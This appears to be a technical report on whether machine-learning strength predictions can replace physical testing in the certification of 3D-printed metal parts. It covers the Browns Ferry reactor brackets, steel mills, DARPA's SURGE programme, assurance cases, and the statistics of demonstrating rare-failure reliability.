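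In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors have long used treatments that trials showed to be effective before anyone understood how they worked. Materials certification already works in much the same way. Engineers can calculate an A-basis value without explaining why one coupon was weaker than another, and Glaessgen and colleagues believe this empirical approach has provided appropriate levels of safety.

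Explanations can also be wrong. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability* that an explanation of a complex model is an approximation, so developers need to check whether it is credible. Even a faithful explanation only describes how the model reached its prediction, and the prediction may still be wrong. For the nine weak specimens at Oak Ridge, an explanation might have correctly reported that the network predicted high strength because the photographs showed few faults, even though the steel broke early.

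Goode and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories take a middle position. They are adding explainability to a maturity scale that Sandia introduced for simulations in 2007 and that influenced the CM4QC scale. Developers would not have to use a "clear-box" model, but they would have to justify choosing a "black-box" one. In EASA's concept paper, the explainability needed depends on the audience. Users need enough information to act on an output, while engineers and accident investigators need to be able to reconstruct what the system did.

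Much of the disagreement is about whether tests can cover the conditions that matter. For the average tensile strength of parts from a fixed process, a manufacturer can break coupons from many builds and measure the model's errors directly, so the case for accepting an unexplained model is fairly strong. Tests alone cannot measure those errors for a fatigue failure that affects one part in ten thousand, so the manufacturer has to argue from causes, such as the largest flaw the process can produce and how fast a crack would grow from it. A neural network that cannot be connected to those causes adds little to that argument, however accurate it is on ordinary parts.

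## How far have predictions been trusted for real parts?

In April 2021 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, restarted a reactor at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama with four 3D-printed steel brackets inside. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *TVA Installs 3D-printed Fuel Assembly Brackets in a Commercial Reactor*, the brackets were the first safety-related 3D-printed parts in a commercial reactor. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had used AI software to monitor the printing, so the case gives some idea of how much an operator and a regulator relied on it.

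### The Browns Ferry brackets

The brackets, called channel fasteners, attach to the top of a fuel assembly and hold the channel that guides cooling water past the fuel. Manufacturers usually machine them from expensive castings. Oak Ridge printed these from 316L steel for the fuel maker Framatome, in the same reactor programme that produced the 6,299 tensile specimens. They are to stay in the reactor for six years, with regular inspections, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear reactor components 3D printed by ORNL now installed*. They are therefore due to come out in 2027.

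Publicity for the project emphasized AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *TVA and Framatome to Load First 3D-Printed Fuel Assembly Bracket* (2020) presented the brackets as a demonstration of the latest advances in 3D printing and artificial intelligence. Power Magazine's *Nuclear First* reported that the brackets were the first physical parts with "digital twins", virtual copies that Oak Ridge created from monitoring data collected during production.

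The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Power Magazine that the vendor's quality assurance programme assured the brackets' reliability, and that TVA had not needed prior approval to install them. TVA used a rule, 10 CFR 50.59, that lets a plant make a change without prior NRC approval if its evaluation shows, among other things, that the change raises the likelihood of a malfunction no more than minimally. The NRC therefore did not have to approve the monitoring software before TVA installed the brackets.

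The quality programme did use Peregrine, software that finds faults in photographs of each layer. In *Quality Procedures for TCR Metal Core Structure Advanced Manufacturing Processes Report*, Russell and Dehoff (2020) describe the procedures that Oak Ridge first tried out on these brackets. They warn that the simplest way to create defects is to supply too little powder, and tell operators to review Peregrine's analysis to make sure that the powder covered every layer completely. This is a check for a visible fault and does not require a predicted strength.

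Most of the other procedures are common in nuclear workshops. Oak Ridge documented the training and qualifications of 18 staff. For each part, it also kept a form recording the settings, any departures from the plan and who did the work during printing, heat treatment, machining and inspection. Oak Ridge made 16 parts, and all of them passed its final inspection before going to Framatome for another. These results are reassuring about the 16 parts but are weak evidence about the process. If the parts were independent, the results would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a process in which up to 17% of parts are defective.

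Genevés and Wiltz (2020), in *Framatome Additive Manufacturing Overview*, report that the four brackets for TVA also had full dimensional, mechanical, chemical and non-destructive checks before they went into the reactor. Oak Ridge did not publish the detailed test plan, so outsiders cannot tell how many specimens were broken in testing. Neither Framatome's account nor the NRC's statement mentions a predicted strength.

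Framatome also planned to examine the brackets visually after each operating cycle, then test their tensile strength and fracture toughness in a shielded laboratory. In a separate programme, it put printed samples of 316L and a nickel alloy into a commercial reactor, to be removed after one, three and five cycles. These tests are especially important because radiation hardens steel and can make it brittle. Models trained only on unirradiated coupons, like the Oak Ridge network, have no training data on this change.

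Oak Ridge National Laboratory had chosen the bracket partly because its shape is simple. It called the project a test case for its digital platform, which it hoped would eventually certify reactor parts quickly. Framatome also planned to use the data in later efforts to certify quality. The brackets therefore supplied evidence for a future prediction method, but they were themselves accepted on the basis of inspection and testing. In a report on the platform, Oak Ridge still listed uncertainty estimates for its machine-learning models as future work.

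### Strength prediction in steel mills

Steel mills predict strength during normal production. A hot-strip mill rolls a hot slab into a thin strip, cools it with water and winds it into a coil. Before the coil leaves, the mill must list its measured properties on a certificate for the customer. *Metallurgical research through implementation* describes the usual procedure, in which technicians test a single sample from one end of the coil.

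One sample may represent a coil poorly. A 25-tonne coil of strip 1.2 metres wide and 3 mm thick is almost 900 metres long, and its ends may cool differently from its middle. In microalloyed steel, which contains small amounts of strengthening elements such as niobium, yield strength can vary by up to 100 MPa along the strip. A model that uses temperature records from the whole length could predict where the strip is likely to be weak, and the mill could then hold the coil back or take another sample.

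Suppliers already sell such systems. One from Primetals Technologies, which builds equipment for steelworks, uses the steel's composition and measured temperatures and deformation to estimate its microstructure and mechanical properties while the mill is running. The system's neural networks keep learning from new data, which suits a mill that receives new test results all day but would be hard to reconcile with aviation's fixed processes.

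Reported accuracy has risen considerably. Agarwal and Shivpuri (2012), in *An On-Line Hierarchical Decomposition Based Bayesian Model for Quality Prediction*, considered the existing models too inaccurate for quality control. *Prediction model based on XGBoost for mechanical properties of steel materials* describes a later model based on 17,710 samples of hot-rolled strip. Its inputs were the amounts of 15 chemical elements and the temperatures at the end of rolling and at coiling. Its reported accuracy on the tenth of the samples held back for testing was 0.999 for tensile strength and 0.963 for elongation, better than that of an ordinary neural network.

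If those figures are R² values, the typical error in tensile strength was about 3% of the spread between samples, or 3 MPa for a spread of 100 MPa. However, a mill makes several coils from one ladle of molten steel, and a random split would have put these nearly identical coils in both the training and test data. The score would then be a fair guide to accuracy when a mill has already tested another coil from the same ladle, but would overstate accuracy for a new grade of steel.

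A hot-strip mill suits prediction because it makes similar products in very large numbers. Ryu notes that a modern mill can produce more than 6 million tons a year. At 25 tonnes a coil, that is roughly 240,000 coils a year, or 660 a day. If technicians test every coil, the mill gets more tensile results in three days than the whole first round of the JMADD titanium programme required.

This flow of results also helps the mill notice when a model goes wrong. Suppose the model's errors normally have a standard deviation of 15 MPa, and a faulty temperature sensor then makes every prediction 10 MPa too high. If the errors are independent, their average over 100 coils has a standard error of only 1.5 MPa, so the fault would be obvious after a few hours of production, once test results came back. A factory that prints 20 brackets a month and breaks four coupons with each build might need months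 to collect as much evidence.

The mill keeps this protection only if it continues to break some samples, but it could break far fewer. If it tested one coil in ten, it would still get about 66 results a day and could find the same sensor fault within a day or so. Without any tests, it would have to wait for customers to complain. The search found no published figure for how much tensile testing these predictions have replaced.

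### Predicting the life of each part

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is paying for a much more ambitious use of prediction. Manufacturers now spend months or years adjusting each printer until it makes metal with known properties, which can cost millions of dollars. DARPA's *SURGE* describes a programme to instead predict the life of every part where it is made, directly from data recorded during production. An armed service could then use the prediction to decide whether to install a part and when to replace it.

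HRL Laboratories in California is one of several teams working on the problem, under an $8.9 million contract from DARPA (*HRL Labs joins SwRI in military additive manufacturing job*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025). The programme combines sensor data, models of the printing process and calculations of how fatigue cracks develop in the microstructure, so it relies on physical causes as well as patterns in past data.

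Computing time is part of the challenge. A supercomputer currently needs an average of 18 months to predict the life of one printed part, according to Texas A&M University's *Transforming the certification process of 3D printed critical components* (2025). DARPA wants the prediction made in three days on a laptop, about 180 times faster, and Texas A&M received $1.6 million to work on this. A faster calculation would make the method practical for ordinary parts, but it would not make the predictions more accurate.

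Tests have to show how accurate the predictions are, and at least one team has planned them. The University of Michigan's *Remote repairs* (2025) describes PRIME, a project that aims to predict the life of parts from different laser powder bed fusion printers. The University of California, San Diego, will help estimate the uncertainty, and Auburn University will load printed parts repeatedly until they break. The tests will be most informative if they include shapes and printers that the developers did not use. The search found announcements of SURGE awards but no published results.

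Honeywell's UK project STRATA, announced in August 2025, aims instead to use advanced simulation to "transform the design process" for critical aircraft systems, according to Jacqueline Castle of the Aerospace Technology Institute (Honeywell Aerospace, 2025). Predictions made during design are easier to accept than predictions used to release a finished part, because engineers can test the design before anyone depends on it. The search found no results from STRATA either.

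### Senvol's estimates of design allowables

The US software company Senvol has applied machine learning to the costliest stage of testing, in which manufacturers break coupons to establish design allowables. In a project funded by the US Air Force through America Makes, Senvol estimated allowables for a printed polymer and compared the results with those from the conventional method in the CMH-17 handbook. The company says its approach was as accurate as the conventional one, and cheaper, faster and more flexible, Additive Manufacturing Media reported. In a statement carried in Thomasnet's *Senvol Demonstrates Machine Learning Approach to Material Allowables*, the company also says that "more research is needed".

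Agreement with one conventional allowable is only modest evidence that a learned estimate is sound, because conventional allowables also vary by chance. If two laboratories each tested 30 coupons of the metal in the earlier example, which had a B-basis value of 572 MPa, the difference between their B-basis values would have a standard deviation of about 7 MPa. A learned estimate could match one laboratory's value closely and still be too high. A better check would compare many estimates, for several materials and machines, with large sets of new tests, and count the estimates for which more of the metal fell below the allowable than the rule permits.

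Senvol also applied its software to 17-4 PH stainless steel under a US Army contract. According to *Senvol Machine Learning Software Demonstrates Accurate Prediction of 3D Printed Metal Performance*, the software produced properties "analogous to material allowables" but not true allowables. A designer could use such values for early calculations, but they would not satisfy a rule requiring formal A-basis or B-basis values.

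Another Air Force project is about requalification. *Senvol to Bring Machine Learning to 3D Printing Process Qualification* describes the change under study as a move to a printer of a different make or model. *Senvol Awarded Program on Delta Qualification*, from Digital Engineering 24/7, gives the aim as showing at lower cost that the new metal is equivalent to the old, with as little new test data as possible. Normally a manufacturer copies its fixed settings to the new machine and tests whether the metal is the same. With a model, it could start from the required properties and search for settings on the new machine that achieve them. Learned models are least reliable after this kind of change, so the manufacturer would still have to break coupons from the new machine. The search for this report found no results from the project.

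Even with conventional testing, military users accept new printed materials slowly. Participants at the National Academies workshop heard that the Air Force took seven years to become willing to test-fly a crewed aircraft with parts made by fused deposition, which builds up melted plastic in layers.

### The path to acceptance in aviation

We found no case of a regulator accepting a machine-learning prediction in place of a required test on a critical part. One may exist, since our search was limited and manufacturers seldom publish the details of their agreements with regulators. In aviation, public discussion is mostly about the narrower step of replacing some inspections of the finished part with monitoring during 3D printing.

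A working group of regulators, manufacturers and equipment suppliers, which meets at joint EASA and FAA workshops, plans to let monitoring replace or supplement conventional inspections of critical printed parts, according to EASA (2025). *Developing a 5 Year Plan to Allow EASA / FAA acceptance*, by Lartategui Atela and Rott (2024), who work for the engine makers ITP Aero and MTU Aero Engines, summarises a meeting in Wichita in September 2024. The regulators at the meeting wanted companies to concentrate on uses that improve safety, especially in more critical parts, and to show a proper correlation between the monitoring data and the condition of the part. The companies were unwilling to share their proprietary monitoring methods but agreed to share lessons and possibly take part in a demonstration.

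The group raised but did not answer the hardest questions: how far manufacturers could reduce the number of test specimens, how much evidence they would need before dropping other inspections, and whether they could drop mechanical testing completely. It also wanted to address the consequences of a false negative, where the monitoring system misses a dangerous flaw.

A simple calculation shows why false negatives are so important. If one part in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw, and monitoring and X-ray inspection each independently miss 10% of such flaws, one part in 100,000 passes both checks with a flaw. Without the X-rays, one in 10,000 does. To show with 95% confidence that monitoring misses no more than 10% of dangerous flaws, a manufacturer would have to test it on at least 29 of them and detect every one. Real flaws like these are rare, so engineers would probably have to create them deliberately,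 and artificial flaws may be easier to find.

NASA's rules for printed spaceflight parts already allow passive monitoring, which records the process without adjusting it, to serve as "a quantitative indicator of part quality, if qualified". But the standards body ASTM wrote in 2022 that there were no well-established procedures for using monitoring in certification, apart from those that individual companies had developed for themselves. Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote in a report on a related kind of metal printing that manufacturers need to qualify the algorithms that interpret the data, and to understand how the faults these algorithms detect affect mechanical properties.

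The aviation working group hopes to fill part of this gap with ARP7068, a recommended practice that the standards organisation SAE International is to publish. It covers powder bed fusion and directed energy deposition. The draft described in Wichita deals with calibrating and qualifying the monitoring system, handling its data, analysing how it could fail and making it part of a factory's quality system. Its stated purpose is to let manufacturers use monitoring as evidence that the process was under control and acceptable, which is a more limited claim than a predicted strength or fatigue life.

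A companion document, ARP7065, defines seven levels of monitoring. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to In Situ Process Monitoring* explains that the lowest level only tracks the machine's inputs, while the highest finds flaws during printing and corrects them automatically. The Wichita group expected directed energy deposition to need automatic correction and thought powder bed fusion might benefit from it too, although such feedback is hard to reconcile with a fixed process.

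ARP7068 is behind schedule. The group intended to send it to a ballot by the end of 2024, but EASA still described it as work in progress for the October 2025 workshop, and the search found no sign that SAE has published it since. The five-year plan runs to 2028 and includes further standards, a demonstration supported by both regulators and a public report. The plan lists SURGE among the projects that should contribute. The next joint workshop is due in February 2027, according to the FAA.

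## What would an assurance case for one part have to show?

A manufacturer that wanted to rely on a predicted strength for a critical part would have to explain its reasons in a way a regulator could check. One way is to write an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that something is safe enough for a stated use. Many engineers call it a safety case. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the idea spread through recommendations made after a factory explosion in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988. The rail, nuclear, aviation and medical industries now use such cases.

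### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts from one broad claim, such as "this bracket will not break in service". Nobody can test that directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test report. They then explain why the narrower claims are enough to support the broad one. They also list their assumptions. If they assume that the furnace always follows the approved cycle, a reviewer can ask to see the furnace records.

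At the University of York, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues adapted this approach to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). In its six stages, engineers define what the wider system needs from the model, turn those needs into measurable requirements, gather data, train the model, verify it on data its developers have not used, and put it into service with monitoring. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument. The full process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking system.

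AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from examples with known answers, as a strength-prediction network does, but its developers had autonomous systems in mind. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through a requirement that a car's software recognise a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. Missing 5% of the frames is tolerable because the car gets many frames of each sign. But a printed bracket has only one production record, so no later record can make up for a wrong prediction.

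Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to set precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the choice of data are still open questions. A manufacturer can therefore complete every AMLAS stage and still have too little evidence.

### An invented titanium bracket

The bracket, factory and numbers in this example are invented. The bracket is made of Ti-6Al-4V and holds the hinge of an aircraft's control surface, so its failure could kill people. Each month, the factory prints two builds of ten brackets on one laser powder bed fusion printer. A neural network predicts the lowest tensile strength in each bracket from photographs and machine logs recorded during printing. The average strength is 1,090 MPa, and the design needs at least 980 MPa.

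| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The factory uses the model only for the tensile strength of this bracket, from this printer and heat treatment | Written limits, and an analysis of the harm a wrong prediction could do | An engineer uses the prediction to estimate fatigue life |
| The training data represent the brackets the factory will make | Coupons cut from brackets, from many builds and powder lots | Most of the coupons are thick bars from good builds |
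| The model rarely overpredicts strength by more than 40 MPa in a new build | Tests on builds that the developers never used | The held-out builds contain no weak metal |
| The model gives no prediction outside its training range | Trials with unfamiliar settings, shapes and sensor faults | The strength changes for a reason that no sensor records |
| Nobody changes the process or the model without a check | Version records, and a list of changes that require new tests | A supplier updates the printer's software without telling the factory |

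The third claim turns a requirement for the aircraft into a requirement for the model. If the factory accepts only brackets with a predicted strength of at least 1,020 MPa, and the model overpredicts by no more than 40 MPa, the real strength of every accepted bracket is at least 980 MPa.

Under AMLAS, developers should consider the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their training data. Relevance is a problem if the coupons are simple bars, because bars may vary less than real parts. For this reason, NASA-STD-6030, NASA's standard for printed spaceflight hardware, requires manufacturers to assume a minimum amount of scatter (NASA, 2021). Suppose 100 coupons average 1,090 MPa with a standard deviation of 30 MPa. The A-basis value, which 99% of the metal should exceed, would be about 1,009 MPa. NASA's minimum standard deviation for 100 coupons is 3.5% of the average, or 38 MPa,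 which lowers the A-basis value to about 988 MPa. A manufacturer can ask NASA to waive the minimum if its data already include the differences between coupons and parts. Because bars may vary less, a network's error on them can also understate its error on brackets, so the factory should cut its test coupons from brackets.

Balanced training data is hard to collect because weak metal is rare. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men. A factory with data almost entirely from sound brackets has a similar gap, and would have to print some faulty ones deliberately to fill it. The strength measurements must also be accurate, so someone should check any very low result before technicians discard it.

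For the claim about new builds, Paterson and colleagues insist that people independent of the developers collect and manage the verification data. These people should also look for hard but realistic cases, which here might include the last build before a filter change. If the team finds no overprediction above 40 MPa in 29 held-out builds, it can be 95% confident that at least 90% of builds would pass the same check. Printing 29 builds takes almost 15 months. Showing with the same confidence that at least 99% of builds would pass would take 299 builds, which is more than 12 years of printing.

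To support the claim about unfamiliar inputs, the factory needs a monitor that withholds the prediction and sends the bracket for conventional tests. The braking system's safety case includes a monitor of this kind, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026). Because the photographs and logs end before heat treatment, the factory needs separate evidence about that step, such as furnace records and tests on coupons that went through the same furnace.

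### Three roles for the same model

The evidence that the factory needs depends on what a wrong prediction could do.

| Role of the model | Effect of wrongly predicting high strength | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to test | A test may miss a weak area, but the factory still breaks the usual number of coupons | Better results than random choice on several held-out builds |
| Releasing a bracket alongside tests | The bracket must still pass every usual test | Error rates from about 29 held-out builds, and a rule for disagreements |
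| Replacing tests | A weak bracket may fly | Hundreds of held-out builds, and proof that the model detects each fault the old tests would have caught |

If the factory uses the model only to choose where to cut coupons, it should still pick some places at random. Otherwise nobody would test the areas that the model wrongly predicts are strong, and its errors there would go undetected.

When the model is used alongside tests, the rule for handling disagreements between them matters most. The factory should be able to reject a bracket that passed its tests because of the model's prediction, but never to approve one that failed. The model can then add to the protection the tests provide without reducing it, as long as the factory doesn't later drop tests because they usually agree with the model.

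Replacing tests is far more demanding. NASA requires at least six tensile coupons, two fatigue coupons, two microstructure samples and one chemistry sample for a separately evaluated build of its most critical printed metal parts. A network that predicts tensile strength could at best replace the six tensile coupons. Even that would be unsafe for this bracket, because those coupons also reveal furnace faults that the network cannot detect.

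NASA makes a similar distinction for sensors. Lanigan (2023) explains in *Role of NDE and In Situ Process Monitoring in Managing Risk* that engineers can use monitoring to spot drift and decide where to look, as long as conventional inspection confirms what they find. To use monitoring as a measure of a part's quality, they must know how often it detects real flaws and check the actual size and position of the flaws in their trials. They must also investigate every warning, and can dismiss one as false only with proof.

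In *Towards Certification of Additively Manufactured Safety-Critical Parts* (2020), Wimer, a US Air Force officer, argues that the Air Force should stop trying to certify individual machines and processes and instead certify how manufacturers collect and analyse data. Each part would then have a "digital passport" to compare with a validated model. This would give evidence about the actual part that will fly, which a fixed process does not. But a passport that recorded only the printing would omit what happened to the part in the furnace.

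### The arithmetic of rare failure

Suppose each bracket has a probability R of surviving a test that represents its service life. If the results are independent, the probability that all of n brackets survive is Rⁿ. To show a reliability of at least R with 95% confidence, the factory needs enough tests without a failure that such a run would have at most a 5% chance if the true reliability were only R:

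Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln R

| Reliability to be shown | Tests with no failure | Time to print the brackets at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 6 weeks |
| 99% | 299 | 15 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 12 years |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 125 years |

The factory would have to destroy every bracket it printed in that time. A single failure would raise the number of tests required from 299 to 473 for 99% reliability, and from about 30,000 to about 47,000 for 99.99%.

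Even these figures are optimistic, because brackets from one build share its faults. The 299 brackets would come from only 30 builds, so if the main danger is a fault that spoils a whole build, the brackets would provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests.

The same arithmetic applies to the model's mistakes. To show that the model misses no more than 1% of weak brackets, the factory would have to test it on 299 weak brackets, and the model would have to catch them all. If one bracket in 100 is weak, the factory would have to print about 30,000 brackets to get that many by chance, so in practice it would have to make weak ones deliberately.

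### Barriers that do not depend on the model

Several independent barriers can make the task manageable. Suppose 299 tests show that no more than one bracket in 100 is dangerously weak. Trials on 29 weak brackets show that X-ray inspection misses no more than 10% of them, and trials on another 29 show the same for a proof load, a deliberate overload that each bracket must survive before use. If the two checks fail independently, the share of brackets that are weak and pass both is at most

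0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This is one in 10,000, after 357 trials instead of about 30,000. The confidence is lower, since all three limits hold together with a probability of only about 86%. The result also depends entirely on independence, so engineers have to ask whether one fault could get past every barrier. For the invented bracket, the answers might be:

| Fault | Model | Witness coupons | X-ray inspection | Proof load |
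|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong furnace temperature | No | Yes | No | Only if the metal is very weak |
| Large gap in one thin arm | If the photographs show signs of it | No | Usually | If the gap is severe |
| Gradual loss of laser power | If the sensors respond to it | Yes, if the coupons span the full height of the build | If it leaves large pores | Only if the metal is very weak |
| Rare foreign particle in the powder | Probably not | Only by luck | If it is large enough and differs in density | Rarely |

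Witness coupons are good at revealing problems that affect the whole build, but NASA warns that they may not reveal local or temporary ones. Inspection covers the part itself, and Mark Benedict of the Air Force Research Laboratory told the National Academies workshop that any printed part that flies must have its whole volume inspected. NASA requires the same for its most critical parts and does not accept even qualified monitoring as a complete replacement for inspection.

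Besides testing strength, proof loading can put an upper bound on the size of any crack in the bracket. For a crack of a given shape, the length at which the metal breaks is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the stress. If a bracket survives 1.5 times its highest service load, any crack in it must be shorter than 1/1.5², or 44%, of the length that would break it in service. The crack may still grow with repeated loads, so engineers must calculate how long it would take to reach the breaking length. Lanigan notes that NASA may accept proof testing as an alternative way to screen critical parts for flaws, if the manufacturer fully justifies it.

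For damage-tolerant design, engineers calculate the smallest initial flaw that could grow to failure within the service life multiplied by a safety factor. *Agency Additive Manufacturing (AM) Certification Support Team (AACT) Risk Reduction* (Park, Tilson and colleagues, 2024) compares this critical size with what inspection can find and with the flaws that a printer normally makes. Suppose X-rays reliably find flaws of 500 micrometres in the bracket, and the printer normally makes pores of up to 150. If the critical size is 800, inspection can rule out dangerous flaws. If it is 300, inspection could miss a dangerous flaw, and the remaining danger comes mainly from printing errors and unusually large pores. If it is 100, ordinary pores could break the bracket, so the factory should change the design or the process.

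A model that recognised printing errors would be most valuable at 300 micrometres. Park and colleagues judged in 2024 that monitoring could not yet detect flaws as reliably as conventional inspection, but that it provided useful engineering information.

### When the model decides what gets inspected

X-raying every bracket is expensive, so the factory might inspect only those that the model flags as suspicious. Suppose the model and the X-rays each miss 10% of weak brackets, independently. If every bracket goes through both checks, and either can reject it, only 1% of the weak ones pass. If the X-rays cover only flagged brackets, a weak one can pass because the model misses it, or because the model flags it and the X-ray misses it:

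0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19

The factory now misses 19% of weak brackets, almost twice as many as it would miss by X-raying every bracket without using the model. The X-rays work as well as before, but they can no longer correct the model's mistakes.

X-raying a random tenth of the unflagged brackets would lower the miss rate only to about 18%. The X-rays are mainly useful as evidence, because they could show the factory what the model misses.

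Other barriers can lose their independence in the same way. If an engineer lowers the proof load for brackets with a high predicted strength, or bases the assumed flaw size on the model's output, one wrong prediction weakens two barriers at once.

People can also create this dependence through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result too readily. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to allow for it when a person is supposed to catch a model's mistakes. The search found no study that measured it in inspectors of printed metal parts, so this report has no reliable figure for it. Suppose an inspector looks at every scan and misses 10% of weak brackets when working alone, but 50% when the screen shows that the model has rated the bracket sound. If the model also misses 10% of weak brackets, the two together miss 5% instead of 1%.

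False alarms can cause the opposite problem. If 10 brackets in 1,000 are weak, and the model flags nine of them along with 5% of the sound ones, inspectors will receive about 58 warnings, of which about 49 are false. The inspectors may start to dismiss warnings, which NASA's rule on investigating every warning should prevent.

The factory could have inspectors record their own verdict before they see the model's. It could also measure the bias directly by mixing scans with known flaws into the normal work, including some that the model has falsely rated "sound".

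### Revalidation and responsibility

The case holds only while its assumptions do, so it should list the events that require new evidence. For the bracket, these would include a new powder supplier, a repaired laser, a software update, a different furnace, a change of shape and any retraining of the model. The list should also include unexpected results, such as a low test result from a witness coupon or a rise in the share of brackets that the monitor rejects.

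Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Benedict told the National Academies workshop that some print runs last several months, during which the lasers can drift out of calibration, so the factory also needs checks at fixed intervals. NASA gives an example schedule for reviewing the normal range of witness results: every five builds up to the tenth, every ten up to the fiftieth, and less often after that. A failed coupon also prompts a review. On NASA's schedule, at two builds a month, the factory would review its model every two and a half months at first, then every five months.

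A review may have to cover the hazards as well as the model's accuracy. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that sometimes identified cancer correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not foreseen this hazard, and it led to a reassessment of the original hazard analysis. Similarly, the bracket's model might correctly flag a weak arm but underestimate how far the weak metal extends.

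If a review finds that the model was wrong, the brackets already in service become suspect. The factory should keep the sensor records and every version of the model, so that engineers can work out which aircraft need inspection.

Someone must also be accountable for each release. Under NASA's standard, the organisation responsible for the design and conformance of the hardware remains responsible for its suppliers' work. By the same logic, the bracket's manufacturer could not pass responsibility to the company that sold it the model. NASA also has senior reviewers examine cracks and flaws of unknown origin in its most critical parts, partly to find out what went wrong in production.

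For the invented bracket, a named engineer should sign each release. The record should contain the predicted strength, the model's version, any warnings, the test results and the reasons for overriding any warning. The engineer also needs the authority and time to refuse a bracket even when the model predicts that it is strong enough, since otherwise the signature adds no protection.
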